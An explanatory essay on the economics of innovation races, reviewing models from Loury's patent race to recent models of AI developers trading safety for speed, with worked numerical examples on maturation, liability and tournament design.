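# Whether winner-take-all innovation races sacrifice safety and quality

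## How economists model innovation races, and where safety enters

In an innovation race, several firms, laboratories or scientists pursue the same result, and the reward depends heavily on who reaches it first. Patents are the usual example, because patent law rewards the first to file. Scientific credit works similarly, since most of it goes to the team that publishes first. Stopping to test and refine a result gives rivals time to finish, so competitors may test too little. Economists have modeled such races formally since the late 1970s, but the early models mainly explain speed and spending and barely address safety.

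In a patent race, the prize goes to whoever finishes first, while in a research and development (R&D) tournament it goes to the best entry at a set date. Spending an extra month on the work before the deadline can therefore win a tournament but lose a patent race. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, explains why a sponsor might prefer a tournament. The sponsor cannot observe how hard researchers work, and no court could verify how good their results are, so an ordinary contract is often infeasible. The sponsor instead promises a fixed prize for the most valuable innovation. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) includes a mixed form, a patent race with a deadline after which an innovation earns nothing.

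Both races and tournaments can have either a winner-take-all prize, which goes entirely or almost entirely to one competitor, or a shared prize, which leaves something for those who come close. In a field experiment at a large life sciences company, *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* found significantly more novel innovation under a winner-take-all prize than when the same money was split among the ten best entries. However, novelty doesn't ensure reliability, and a very novel entry may work badly.

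### The Loury race

Much of the later work builds on the model in Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*. Each of n identical firms spends xᵢ once, at the outset. This spending determines the firm's rate h(xᵢ), which is its chance per unit of time of finishing, given that it has not finished already. At a rate of 0.2 a year, a firm working alone would take five years on average to finish. More spending raises the rate, eventually with diminishing returns. The first firm to finish takes a prize V, and the others get nothing.

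The rate stays constant throughout, so a firm that has worked for four years is no closer to success than it was on the first day. This is unrealistic, but it keeps the mathematics short. The rates of independent firms add up. If H is the sum of all the rates, the chance that nobody has finished by time t is e^(−Ht), and firm i wins at about time t with probability density h(xᵢ)e^(−Ht). Discounting the prize at an interest rate r and adding up over all possible dates gives the firm's expected payoff:

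V × h(xᵢ) / (r + H) − xᵢ

The firm's chance of winning is its share of the total rate, h(xᵢ)/H, and the r in the denominator accounts for the wait. Loury treated the prize as a perpetual flow of income, but the version here uses a lump sum, following Hinnosaar's *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018). That paper also shows that when firms are very patient and the rate is proportional to spending, the race becomes a lottery in which each firm's chance of winning is its share of the money spent.

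Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 million dollars, the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, and achieving a success rate of h per year costs 300 × h² million dollars. If each firm spends 12 million, each has a success rate of 0.2 and an expected profit of 100 × 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.4) − 12 = 28 million. This is the equilibrium, because neither firm can gain by changing its spending if the other's stays the same. Both would do better if each spent 5 million, but then either could gain by raising its spending to 12 million.

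| Spending by A and B (millions) | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | Average wait for the innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 2.5 years |
| 5 and 5 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 3.9 years |
| 12 and 5 | 34.6 | 25.1 | 3.0 years |

The firms overspend because part of each firm's gain from spending more is a prize that its rival would otherwise have won. *Distributional Competition* (2026) makes the general point that a firm values winning the full prize, whereas a social planner would count only how much sooner the firm makes the discovery than its rivals would have.

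Adding a third firm to the example lowers each firm's spending from 12 million to about 10 million, raises the total from 24 million to about 30 million, and shortens the average wait to 1.8 years. This matches Loury's finding that as more firms compete, each spends less but the innovation arrives earlier. Loury also concluded that each firm spends more than is socially best, and that too many firms enter when research has increasing returns at small scale. Both conclusions leave out any benefit to society beyond the prize. If an innovation is worth far more to the public than its inventor can collect, a faster race may be good. Duplicated work is also not always wasted. The economics blog IPdigIT, drawing on the economist Suzanne Scotchmer, points out that several teams with different ideas are more likely to solve a problem than one team.

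### Later versions

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, had firms pay for research continuously until somebody wins, and this reversed one of Loury's results: more rivals now make each firm spend more, since a crowded race ends sooner and the bills stop with it. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, compared the speed of research, the number of competing laboratories and the riskiness of the projects they choose, and found that a market may produce research that is too fast and too cautious. (Risk in their paper is the gamble on an uncertain line of research. It has nothing to do with danger to the public.)

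In 1987, Harris and Vickers replaced the single-stage race with a tug-of-war over many steps. Their main finding, as Hammond (2022) recounts in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies*, is that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap between them closes. It isn't clear that people behave this way. In Daniel Zizzo's 2002 laboratory version, leaders clearly outspent followers only after a large gap had opened, although Hammond notes that Zizzo's cost rules and limited budgets differed from those in the theory.

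In the models of 1979 and 1980, no firm can take a lead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) observed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that this happens when past research has no effect on today's chance of discovery, so every firm competes hard until the end. In their own model, past research does affect that chance. If the race cannot support two firms to the finish and the follower has no way to overtake, even a tiny head start makes the follower drop out. If the follower can leap ahead, for instance by completing an intermediate stage first, it may keep competing.

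Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares a secure leader to a sailing boat that can stay ahead by blocking its rivals' wind, without adding sail. Such a leader has time to spare, unlike the firms in Loury's race. But Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the follower works harder than the leader and catches up, so a lead may not last.

### Where quality enters

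In all of these models, an innovation is either finished or unfinished, and money buys only speed. The models have no variable for how well the product works, how thoroughly its maker tested it or whom it might injure. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a patent scholar, wrote in Jotwell in 2021 that many racing models omit quality altogether. The models therefore predict earlier discovery, more total spending and several firms paying for the same work, but not whether firms cut corners. A firm in Loury's race that has a working result gains nothing by holding it back, because the result would not improve.

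Racing leads to corner-cutting only when waiting would improve the result. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) and *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) model this by letting researchers choose a maturation time, the time they spend improving and testing a working result before they release it. Waiting risks preemption, or losing some or all of the reward because a rival finishes first.

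Suppose one firm in the two-firm example has a working product with a defect that six months of testing would remove. Its rival is still working at a success rate of 0.2 a year and will release its own product as soon as it has one, so there is a 9.5 per cent chance that the rival will finish during the testing and take the whole prize. Together with the lost interest, this risk means the delay costs the first firm about 14 million of its 100 million. A firm with no rival would lose only the interest, about 5 million. It would therefore fix a defect that would otherwise cost it 10 million, while a firm in a race would release the product with the defect. Both would fix a defect that would cost them 20 million.

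Racing makes testing more costly, but firms still have a reason to test. The size of the increase depends on contest sensitivity, which is how strongly a small lead in time raises the chance of winning. If the rival's rate were 0.8 instead of 0.2, the same six months of testing would cost about 36 million, and the firm would ship the product even with the 20-million defect.

It also matters who bears the losses from a defect, and arguments about racing often fail to separate them. Some of the loss falls on the maker, which has to redo work, honour warranties or watch customers leave. A firm that releases early despite these costs may be making a sound business judgment. Some falls on buyers and users, who discover the fault only after they have come to rely on the product. In protein structure mapping, the field Hill and Stein study, improving a poor structure usually takes an entirely new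 experiment, and the team that needs the better structure has to pay for it. The remaining loss is external harm, which falls on people other than the competitor who caused the failure. The clearest victims are people who never bought or used the product, such as those living under a flight path.

In the example of the 20-million defect, with the rival's rate again set at 0.2, the maker tests if it bears all of the harm. If buyers bear half and cannot see the fault in advance, the maker counts only 10 million and tests only if it has no rival. If outsiders bear 16 million, the maker counts only 4 million, which is less than the interest on six months' delay, so it skips testing even without a rival. A dangerous product is therefore poor evidence of a race. Where most of the harm falls on outsiders, ending the race would not be enough to make the maker test.

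Economists have to model larger-scale dangers with a separate term. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology, where each advance of the frontier raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. That risk is a function of how far the leading firm has gone. Each firm fears for its own profits but has no such reason to consider its rival's losses.

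### What a fair test needs

In theory, a race might lower quality, but it is hard to measure whether this happens in practice, and there are few empirical studies of races. Even identifying a race is difficult, as IPdigIT notes, because firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a rival.

A fair test must compare projects with large and small rewards for finishing first. It also needs a measure of quality that does not simply track importance. Hill and Stein reject citation counts because a careless paper may still be cited often if its topic matters or its author is well known. As a practical matter, they also require discoveries discrete enough to compare and a way to tell who was working on nearly the same thing.

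The hardest requirement to meet is a comparison group that does the same work without racing. The most valuable problems attract the most competitors, but they may also be the hardest, and hard problems yield rougher results even without a race. Hill and Stein therefore study a second group of scientists who solve the same kind of structure but care less about publishing first. If difficulty alone explained poor quality, quality should fall just as steeply with a project's importance in both groups.

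Most well-known stories about racing fall far short of this standard. When a product fails after a hurried launch, nobody can observe how the same engineers would have done without a rival. A drop in quality alone also does not show that the race was a mistake, because users gain from having the product sooner.

There are broadly three views of how racing affects safety and quality. The first is that racing to be first generally lowers both, because a rival can take the prize while a competitor is still testing. The second is that the effect depends on what the prize rewards and who bears the harm, so judging the contest on quality or making firms pay for their own failures can encourage safety and quality instead. The third is that being first is worth less than racers believe, because later entrants can copy the leader, learn from its mistakes or offer something better.

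## The view that racing to be first lowers safety and quality as a rule

Charles Darwin complained about rushed science long before economists modeled it. Hill and Stein recount that he disliked the custom of naming a species after whoever described it first, because it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". People who hold the first of the three views think his complaint applies to any contest that rewards arriving first. They expect competitors to skimp on quality and safety even if each is careful by temperament and would prefer a slower contest. Most of the support for this view is theoretical, and the best of it comes from one model of scientific publishing and several of AI development.

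### Refining a finished idea

A simplified version of the maturation model shows how much refinement a scientist gives up because of a rival. After m years of refinement, the quality of her work is 1 − e^(−m), which is 0.63 after one year and 0.86 after two, and approaches 1. Her reward is proportional to quality, and she discounts the future at a rate r. A rival may publish first, at a constant rate λ per year, in which case she gets nothing, as in the version by Bobtcheff and colleagues. The chance that nobody has preempted her by year m is e^(−λm), so her expected payoff is proportional to:

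e^(−(r + λ)m) × (1 − e^(−m))

The threat of preemption works like a higher interest rate. If r is the interest rate and λ is the yearly risk of being preempted, an innovator gains by continuing as long as quality is growing, in percentage terms, faster than r + λ. In this example, quality Q grows at a rate of 1 − Q per year, so she stops when (1 − Q)/Q = r + λ, which gives Q = 1/(1 + r + λ).

With an interest rate of 10 per cent and no rival, a researcher works for 2.4 years and reaches a quality of 0.91. If a rival may preempt her, at a rate of 0.9 a year, she publishes after about eight months, at a quality of 0.5. She knows the work is half finished, but continuing isn't worth the risk of being preempted.

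A reward for the loser weakens this effect. The last column of the table shows the case in which a scientist who comes second still earns half of what the winner would earn for the same work and cannot tell whether she has lost until she publishes.

| Rival's rate per year | Maturation time, loser gets nothing | Quality, loser gets nothing | Quality, loser gets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 years | 0.91 | 0.91 |
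| 0.4 | 1.1 years | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 years | 0.50 | 0.78 |

A researcher whose rival publishes first now loses half the reward instead of all of it. The longer she has been working, the more likely it is that a rival has already published. If one has, she loses little by continuing to work.

In the full model by Hill and Stein, the rival also chooses a maturation time. Let g be the chance that the rival is working on the same project at all, φ the loser's reward as a fraction of the winner's, and Δ the largest possible gap between their starting dates. Both scientists then stop when the percentage growth in quality falls to:

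r + g(1 − φ) / (Δ × (2 − g(1 − φ)))

The second term is the effect of the race. It is zero if the loser earns as much as the winner or if there is certainly no rival, and small if the starting dates could be far apart. If one scientist hurries, the other hurries too, but by less, so both settle on a shorter maturation time rather than rushing to publish immediately.

In Hill and Stein's model, scientists rush the most valuable projects because those projects attract more rivals. A project's value doesn't directly affect how long scientists let it mature, since it multiplies the payoff from every possible maturation time equally. Hill and Stein prove that valuable projects attract more rivals by supposing the opposite. If scientists invested less in starting the more valuable of two projects, that project would have less competition and more time to mature. It would then be the better project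 in every respect, and scientists would want to invest more in it, which is a contradiction. Hill and Stein went on to find the same pattern of rushing the most valuable projects in work on protein structures.

Society benefits equally whichever scientist publishes first, so the best maturation time for society is the one a scientist with no rival would choose. All the quality lost to racing is therefore a social loss in this model. The duplicated effort still has some value. If each scientist has a 60 per cent chance of starting the project successfully, having two scientists raises the chance that at least one does to 84 per cent.

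The pressure also varies between competitors. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that a researcher who is better at discovering or developing ideas always lets them mature longer than a weaker opponent. Being closer to the technological frontier makes maturation more valuable, which offsets some of the damage from the race.

### Using a lead to pay for safety

A poor protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which cutting corners can end in disaster for every competitor. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

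In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The other teams value the winner's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays behind as long as:

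(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety it can without losing the race. That level is Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

Suppose the lead is 0.2, so the leader could take a fifth of all possible precautions and still tie with a follower that took none. If enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. The follower could win only with a safety level of about 0.05, which would make winning worth about 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05, so the follower has no reason to try. If enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.4 would be enough for full safety.

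Enmity in this sense doesn't require hostility. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that teams may prefer a rival's success to a disaster simply because the first-mover advantage is weak, or because a disaster would damage an economy they depend on. A winner-take-all prize raises enmity because losers gain little from a rival's success.

In the 2013 paper's model, information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. A team that knows nothing takes full precautions because cutting safety would only slightly improve its average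 odds of winning. Once both teams can see that they are close, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. Seeing a large lead doesn't offset this added risk, because a team that knew nothing would already have taken full precautions.

Adding teams to a race usually makes a disaster more likely, but it can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

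The model is very simple. It assumes that safety trades off against speed one for one, and that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The percentages depend on these assumptions, so they are weak evidence about any real race. But the argument about the follower requires only that the follower can trade safety for speed and would rather win than have the leader win.

### More firms, and racing at a loss

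In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) describe firms racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Each firm must divide resources such as chips and engineers between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once it arrives.

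If more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. The industry then moves faster overall, and the AGI it produces is more dangerous. This is worse than in Loury's race, where extra rivals also bring the innovation forward but cannot make it less safe.

The three economists also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

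Racing can be rational for each firm even when it leaves all of them worse off, as a made-up example shows. Four equal firms race for a prize worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 100. The chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent if all four race and 35 per cent if one drops out. A firm that stays has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, a one in four chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is 15 − 40 = −25. A firm that leaves gets no prize and still faces the 35 per cent risk, so its expected payoff is −35. Every firm therefore stays, although each would be better off if nobody raced, with a payoff of 0.

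*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* is less pessimistic about giving firms more resources than about adding more firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. With few firms, UChicago News reports, extra resources may improve safety because developers can spend more on both speed and safety.

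*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger argument that even an enormous catastrophe deters no one if it would hit every player equally. The risk appears in each player's payoff whether that player moves now or waits, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. In the example above, 35 of the 40 percentage points of risk cancel. The other five don't, because they depend on whether the firm takes part. If leaving cut the risk from 40 per cent to below 25, a firm would leave. The conclusion that danger never slows a race is therefore too strong wherever one competitor's choice substantially affects the total risk. In their two-firm model of a shared disaster, Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

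### How much faster a race might go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between racing and coordinating. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Safety research continues at a fixed rate, so a slower developer knows more about how to control its models by the time they reach a given level of capability.

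A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the business of all of them. If there is none, each developer keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Three quantities matter for the decision to wait another month:

- r is the monthly discount rate.
- κ is the contest sensitivity. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ.
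- π is the prize as a share of everything at stake in the industry, or Π/(Π + NB).

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the whole industry took one more month, cumulative hazard would fall by an amount V. A single developer that waits a month lowers it by only V/N, because it accounts for one Nth of the danger.

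Against this benefit, the developer loses r from receiving its payoff a month later. It also loses ground in the contest. In an even race its chance of winning is 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that chance by about κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying by the prize and dividing by what the developer expects to own, Π/N + B, turns this into a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. So the developer waits only if:

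V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π. The right-hand side is the threshold V must reach to justify another month of delay. If a common limit slows every developer equally, no developer falls behind and the industry counts the whole reduction in danger, so the threshold is only r.

Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, a contest sensitivity of 0.075 and a prize share of one half. The racing hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common limit. A racing developer would wait another month only if that cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while developers acting together would wait for a cut of 0.0025.

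This large gap in hurdles leads to a large gap in time. An extra month of safety research removes a lot of danger when developers are moving fast, but less as they slow down, and they stop slowing when the benefit of another month no longer clears the hurdle. Racing developers stop at a 50 per cent research share and finish the takeoff period in 18 months. Under the common limit that maximizes their joint payoff, they would cut research to 0.06 per cent and take 69 months, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 6 per cent. The period isn't longer still because available computing power doubles every six months, so a tiny share eventually amounts to a lot of computing power.

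Much of the scenario behind these figures is assumed. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also takes from that example a target of 40 per cent risk under a stricter safety regime, and uses it to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. The discount rate and the size of the prize are assumptions too. Gan chose the contest sensitivity to make racing developers pick the 50 per cent research share, so the 8.3 per cent is not independent evidence that rivalry is strong. It shows how strong rivalry would have to be if developers who believed in a danger of this size still went that fast.

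Two separate forces raise the racing hurdle. One is the contest for the prize. The other is that each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Gan removes them one at a time:

| | Hurdle, per cent a month | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75 | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it creates | 2.75 | about 37 months | 33% |
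| Common limit | 0.25 | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common limit, or 91 per cent of the gap. If developers already count all the danger they create, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 per cent. The share depends on the order because the contest and developers' disregard for danger multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger will take three times as much of it for the same improvement in its odds. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent.

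In the model, the contest also matters less if the danger is smaller. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and the average share due to the contest falls to 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, discounting and the uncounted danger would push developers past a 50 per cent research share even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but these estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous.

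The number of developers has a strong effect here too. With the prize fixed at three times the value of one developer's business, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Research shares rise from 11 to 50 to 95 per cent, the most the model allows. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors divide a fixed stock of resources among more firms, whereas each new developer in this model brings its own computing power, so the mechanisms differ. The results also differ if each new developer adds its own danger to the total, because Gan finds that research shares can then fall as the number of developers grows, even though the total risk still rises in the cases calculated.

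### Races among imitators

The competitors described so far calculate their best strategy. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, reach a similar result with developers who copy whatever has worked for others. In their model, a safe developer moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed s but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. The outcome then depends on p, the probability that an unsafe developer loses its gains to a disaster, and s, the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. If p is greater than 1 − 1/s, everyone does better when all are safe than when all are unsafe. But safe behavior spreads by imitation only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer that competes with a safe one takes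 the whole prize if it avoids disaster. If cutting corners makes development 50 per cent faster, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When p is between them, developers end up unsafe although they would all gain from safety.

Outside that range there is no conflict. Above 78 per cent, the danger to the developer is enough to make safety spread. Below 33 per cent, developers are better off taking the risk, and a safety rule would lower their average payoff. In long races, where steady earnings matter more than the final prize, safe developers often prevail even at moderate risks. According to Han and colleagues, these results change little if a setback also harms other competitors. So even here, racing doesn't always lower safety, and when it does, the racers are not always worse off.

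### Assumptions behind the models

In all these models, the first to finish wins, and better work never improves the odds of winning. A scientist with a rough protein structure beats one who publishes an excellent structure a week later. In the maturation model, higher quality does increase the winner's reward, but nobody compares the two entries before awarding credit. None of the models includes customers who reject an unreliable product or a gatekeeper who holds it back. In the model by Han and colleagues, the closest thing to a gatekeeper is a monitor who sometimes catches unsafe developers and cancels their earnings for that round.

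Another assumption in the models is that safety work delays a product. This is often true of a final round of testing, but less clearly true of earlier work, since finding a fault in the first month may save engineers from rebuilding the product in the tenth. A careful firm could then also be the faster one, and a race would give firms no reason to cut that early work.

Competitors choose separately and weigh only their own losses, not harm to people with no stake in the contest. Even the 69 months under Gan's common limit are best only for the developers. Counting deaths or damage outside the industry would favor going slower, while counting what consumers gain from better AI would favor going faster.

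Arriving later never brings an advantage of its own. A runner-up may get a share of the credit or take some comfort in a rival's success, but it cannot copy the winner's design, avoid the winner's mistakes or win over customers whom the first product disappointed. The competitors also judge correctly how much winning is worth. If they overestimate it, they may still rush, but they would be giving up quality for a smaller prize than they think.

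## The view that it depends on what the prize rewards and who bears the harm

People who hold the second view blame careless work on contests in which the first result always wins and others bear much of the harm, not on rivalry itself. Most of the models behind the first view assume both conditions.

### When a judge compares the entries

In Taylor's research tournament, each firm can pay for one attempt per period until the deadline. Every attempt produces an innovation of random value, and each firm submits its best one. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999) explain in *Acquisition Reform* that the best strategy is to keep trying until an attempt reaches some value z and then stop.

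Suppose two firms compete for 16 million dollars over two periods. An attempt costs 3 million, and its quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a firm's first attempt has a quality of exactly z, and its rival also stops at z, a second attempt raises its chance of winning by (1 + z)(1 − z)²/2 on average. The firm is indifferent when this gain, multiplied by the prize, equals the cost of the attempt:

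16 × (1 + z)(1 − z)²/2 = 3

The solution is z = 0.5, so a firm tries again if its first attempt falls below 0.5. In a patent race it would submit whatever it had.

| Contest | Expected quality of the winning entry | Total spending (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, prize guaranteed | 0.50 | 3 |
| Two firms, first entry wins | 0.50 | 6 |
| Two firms, best entry wins | 0.78 | 9 |
| Three firms, best entry wins | 0.83 | 13.5 |
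| Four firms, best entry wins | 0.85 | 15.9 |

Judging the two firms on quality raises the expected result from 0.50 to 0.78. Choosing the better of two first attempts would give 0.67, and the rest of the gain comes from firms redoing poor work. A firm with a guaranteed prize has no reason to redo anything, so rivalry improves quality here.

Taylor finds that each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants grows, so a sponsor should limit the number of entrants. In the example, effort falls once a fourth firm enters. Each firm then has such a small chance of winning that it settles for a quality of 0.33, and the fourth firm adds little for its cost.

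Fullerton and colleagues tested Taylor's model on 103 students, who paid for random numbers between 0 and 999 and won a prize if they held the highest in their group. Most students followed some rule for when to stop buying, although many stopped too early or too late, and the average winning number was close to the model's prediction. In long tournaments with many competitors, some groups spent too much. The experiment supports the model's account of effort, but it could not test whether competitors neglect hidden faults, because the product was only a number.

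A fixed prize gives a firm no reward for winning by a wide margin. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, find that a buyer can often do best by inviting two suppliers to innovate and then letting each bid the prize it wants. The buyer chooses the best combination of quality and price, even though it could not prove the quality in court. If one design is worth 80 million to the buyer and the other 60 million, the better supplier can charge just under 20 million, because its rival has already paid for its research and would accept almost nothing. If the better design were worth 90 million, its supplier could charge almost 30 million. When one supplier is more efficient, Che and Gale recommend handicapping it to give the weaker one a reason to keep trying.

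Tournaments do not remove competitive pressure. Protopappas and Rietzke (2025), in *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers*, note an earlier proof that some patent races are strategically equivalent to tournaments. Competitors may therefore spend as much in a tournament as in a patent race, but on quality rather than speed.

A sponsor's prize also has to compete with the market, because a judge has little influence over a competitor who can earn more elsewhere. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) describes how John Hyatt invented celluloid to win a prize from a billiard ball manufacturer that wanted a substitute for ivory. He then realized that celluloid had wider uses and patented it instead of claiming the prize.

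### When the maker pays for its failures

A competitor may also test carefully because a failure could lead a court to award damages, force a recall that wipes out the profit, or make customers refuse to buy its next product. In the earlier example of the defective product, testing cost the firm about 5 million dollars without a rival and about 14 million with one, so a firm with a rival tests only if its own share of the harm is more than about 14 million.

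| Share of the harm the maker pays | Smallest harm that makes it test, no rival (millions) | Smallest harm that makes it test, with a rival (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 14 |
| 50% | 10 | 28 |
| 20% | 24 | 70 |
| 10% | 49 | 139 |

If the maker pays for all the harm, the race changes its decision only for defects that would cause between 5 and 14 million of harm. If it pays a tenth, the range is 49 to 139 million. Reducing the maker's share therefore lets larger defects through with or without a race, and also makes the race more harmful.

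Reputation, like liability, can discourage a firm from selling a faulty product, provided customers learn about the fault and can buy from someone else. Both are weaker deterrents when the loss comes later. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a firm counts a loss ten years away at only 37 per cent of its value.

### Two firms deciding when to release

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) combine liability with a first-mover advantage. They begin with a single firm whose AI product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns the firm 1 in each period and gives consumers a benefit of C. An unsafe product causes harm D, of which the firm pays L, and the firm then withdraws it.

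The firm can release the product in the first period or test it first. Tests never reject a safe product, but they catch an unsafe one only with probability β. If 56 per cent of products are unsafe and the tests catch three quarters of them, a product that passes still has a 24 per cent chance of being unsafe. With δ as the weight on second-period payoffs, the two choices are worth:

- Release now: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL
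- Test first: δ × [(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L], or zero if the firm would rather never release

If both periods count equally, tests that catch fewer than half of unsafe products make no difference to the firm, which releases at once or not at all.

The firm's timing matches what is best for society when:

L = D/(1 + C)

If consumers gain C times as much as the firm earns, the firm receives 1/(1 + C) of the total benefit and should pay for the same fraction of the harm. When consumers gain three times as much, for example, it should pay for a quarter. Making it pay for all the harm would delay the product too long, because the firm would bear all the risk but receive only a quarter of the benefit.

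Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. The risks of the two products have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the products are always both safe or both unsafe. Firms that release in the same period split the market equally. If one releases a safe product first and the other follows in the second period, the first keeps a market share k greater than half.

Suppose the tests are perfect, both periods count equally, and the whole market is worth 100 million dollars a period. Liability is also 100 million, the chance that a product is unsafe is 56 per cent, and the first mover keeps 80 per cent of the market. Releasing an untested product in the first period then brings in 44 million on average but incurs 56 million in liability, a loss of 12 million. A firm that releases alone bears the whole loss, while two firms that release together lose 6 million each. Since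 perfect tests would show whether a product is safe without releasing it, the firms' joint profit is highest if both wait.

Releasing early still has an advantage if both products turn out to be safe. A firm that releases before its rival then earns 80 million in the second period instead of 50 million, and a firm that matches an early rival earns 50 million instead of 20 million. In both cases, the expected gain is 30 million times the chance that both products are safe.

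| Correlation between the products | Chance that both are safe | Expected gain from early release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 5.8 million | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 32% | 9.5 million | Both wait or both rush |
| 1 | 44% | 13.2 million | Both rush |

Firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar, because a firm with a safe product is then more likely to face a rival that also has one. An early start only helps against such a rival, because if the rival's product is unsafe, the firm will have the market to itself whenever it enters. Choi and colleagues consider this important for AI because developers build many systems from a few large, general-purpose foundation models, and these systems may inherit the same flaws.

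The middle row is what they call a race driven by "fear of missing out". The gain of 9.5 million is less than the 12 million a firm loses by releasing alone, but more than the 6 million it loses by releasing alongside a rival. Each firm therefore does what it expects the other to do. If both rush, each ends up 6 million worse off than if both had waited.

When tests are imperfect and products are similar, a firm can learn from the success or failure of a rival's release whether its own product is likely to be safe, so it may prefer to let the rival go first. Both firms may then wait, even though releasing early would increase their joint profit. Greater similarity usually makes firms more hesitant in this situation.

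Choi and colleagues divide the outcomes into three regimes, setting liability equal to one period's profit and weighting the periods equally. If the first mover keeps 80 per cent of the market, the boundaries are:

| Chance that a product is unsafe | Possible distortion |
|---|---|
| 50 to 62% | Both firms rush when they should wait |
| 62 to 73% | Too few firms release early |
| Above 73% | None, since firms wait whether they compete or cooperate |

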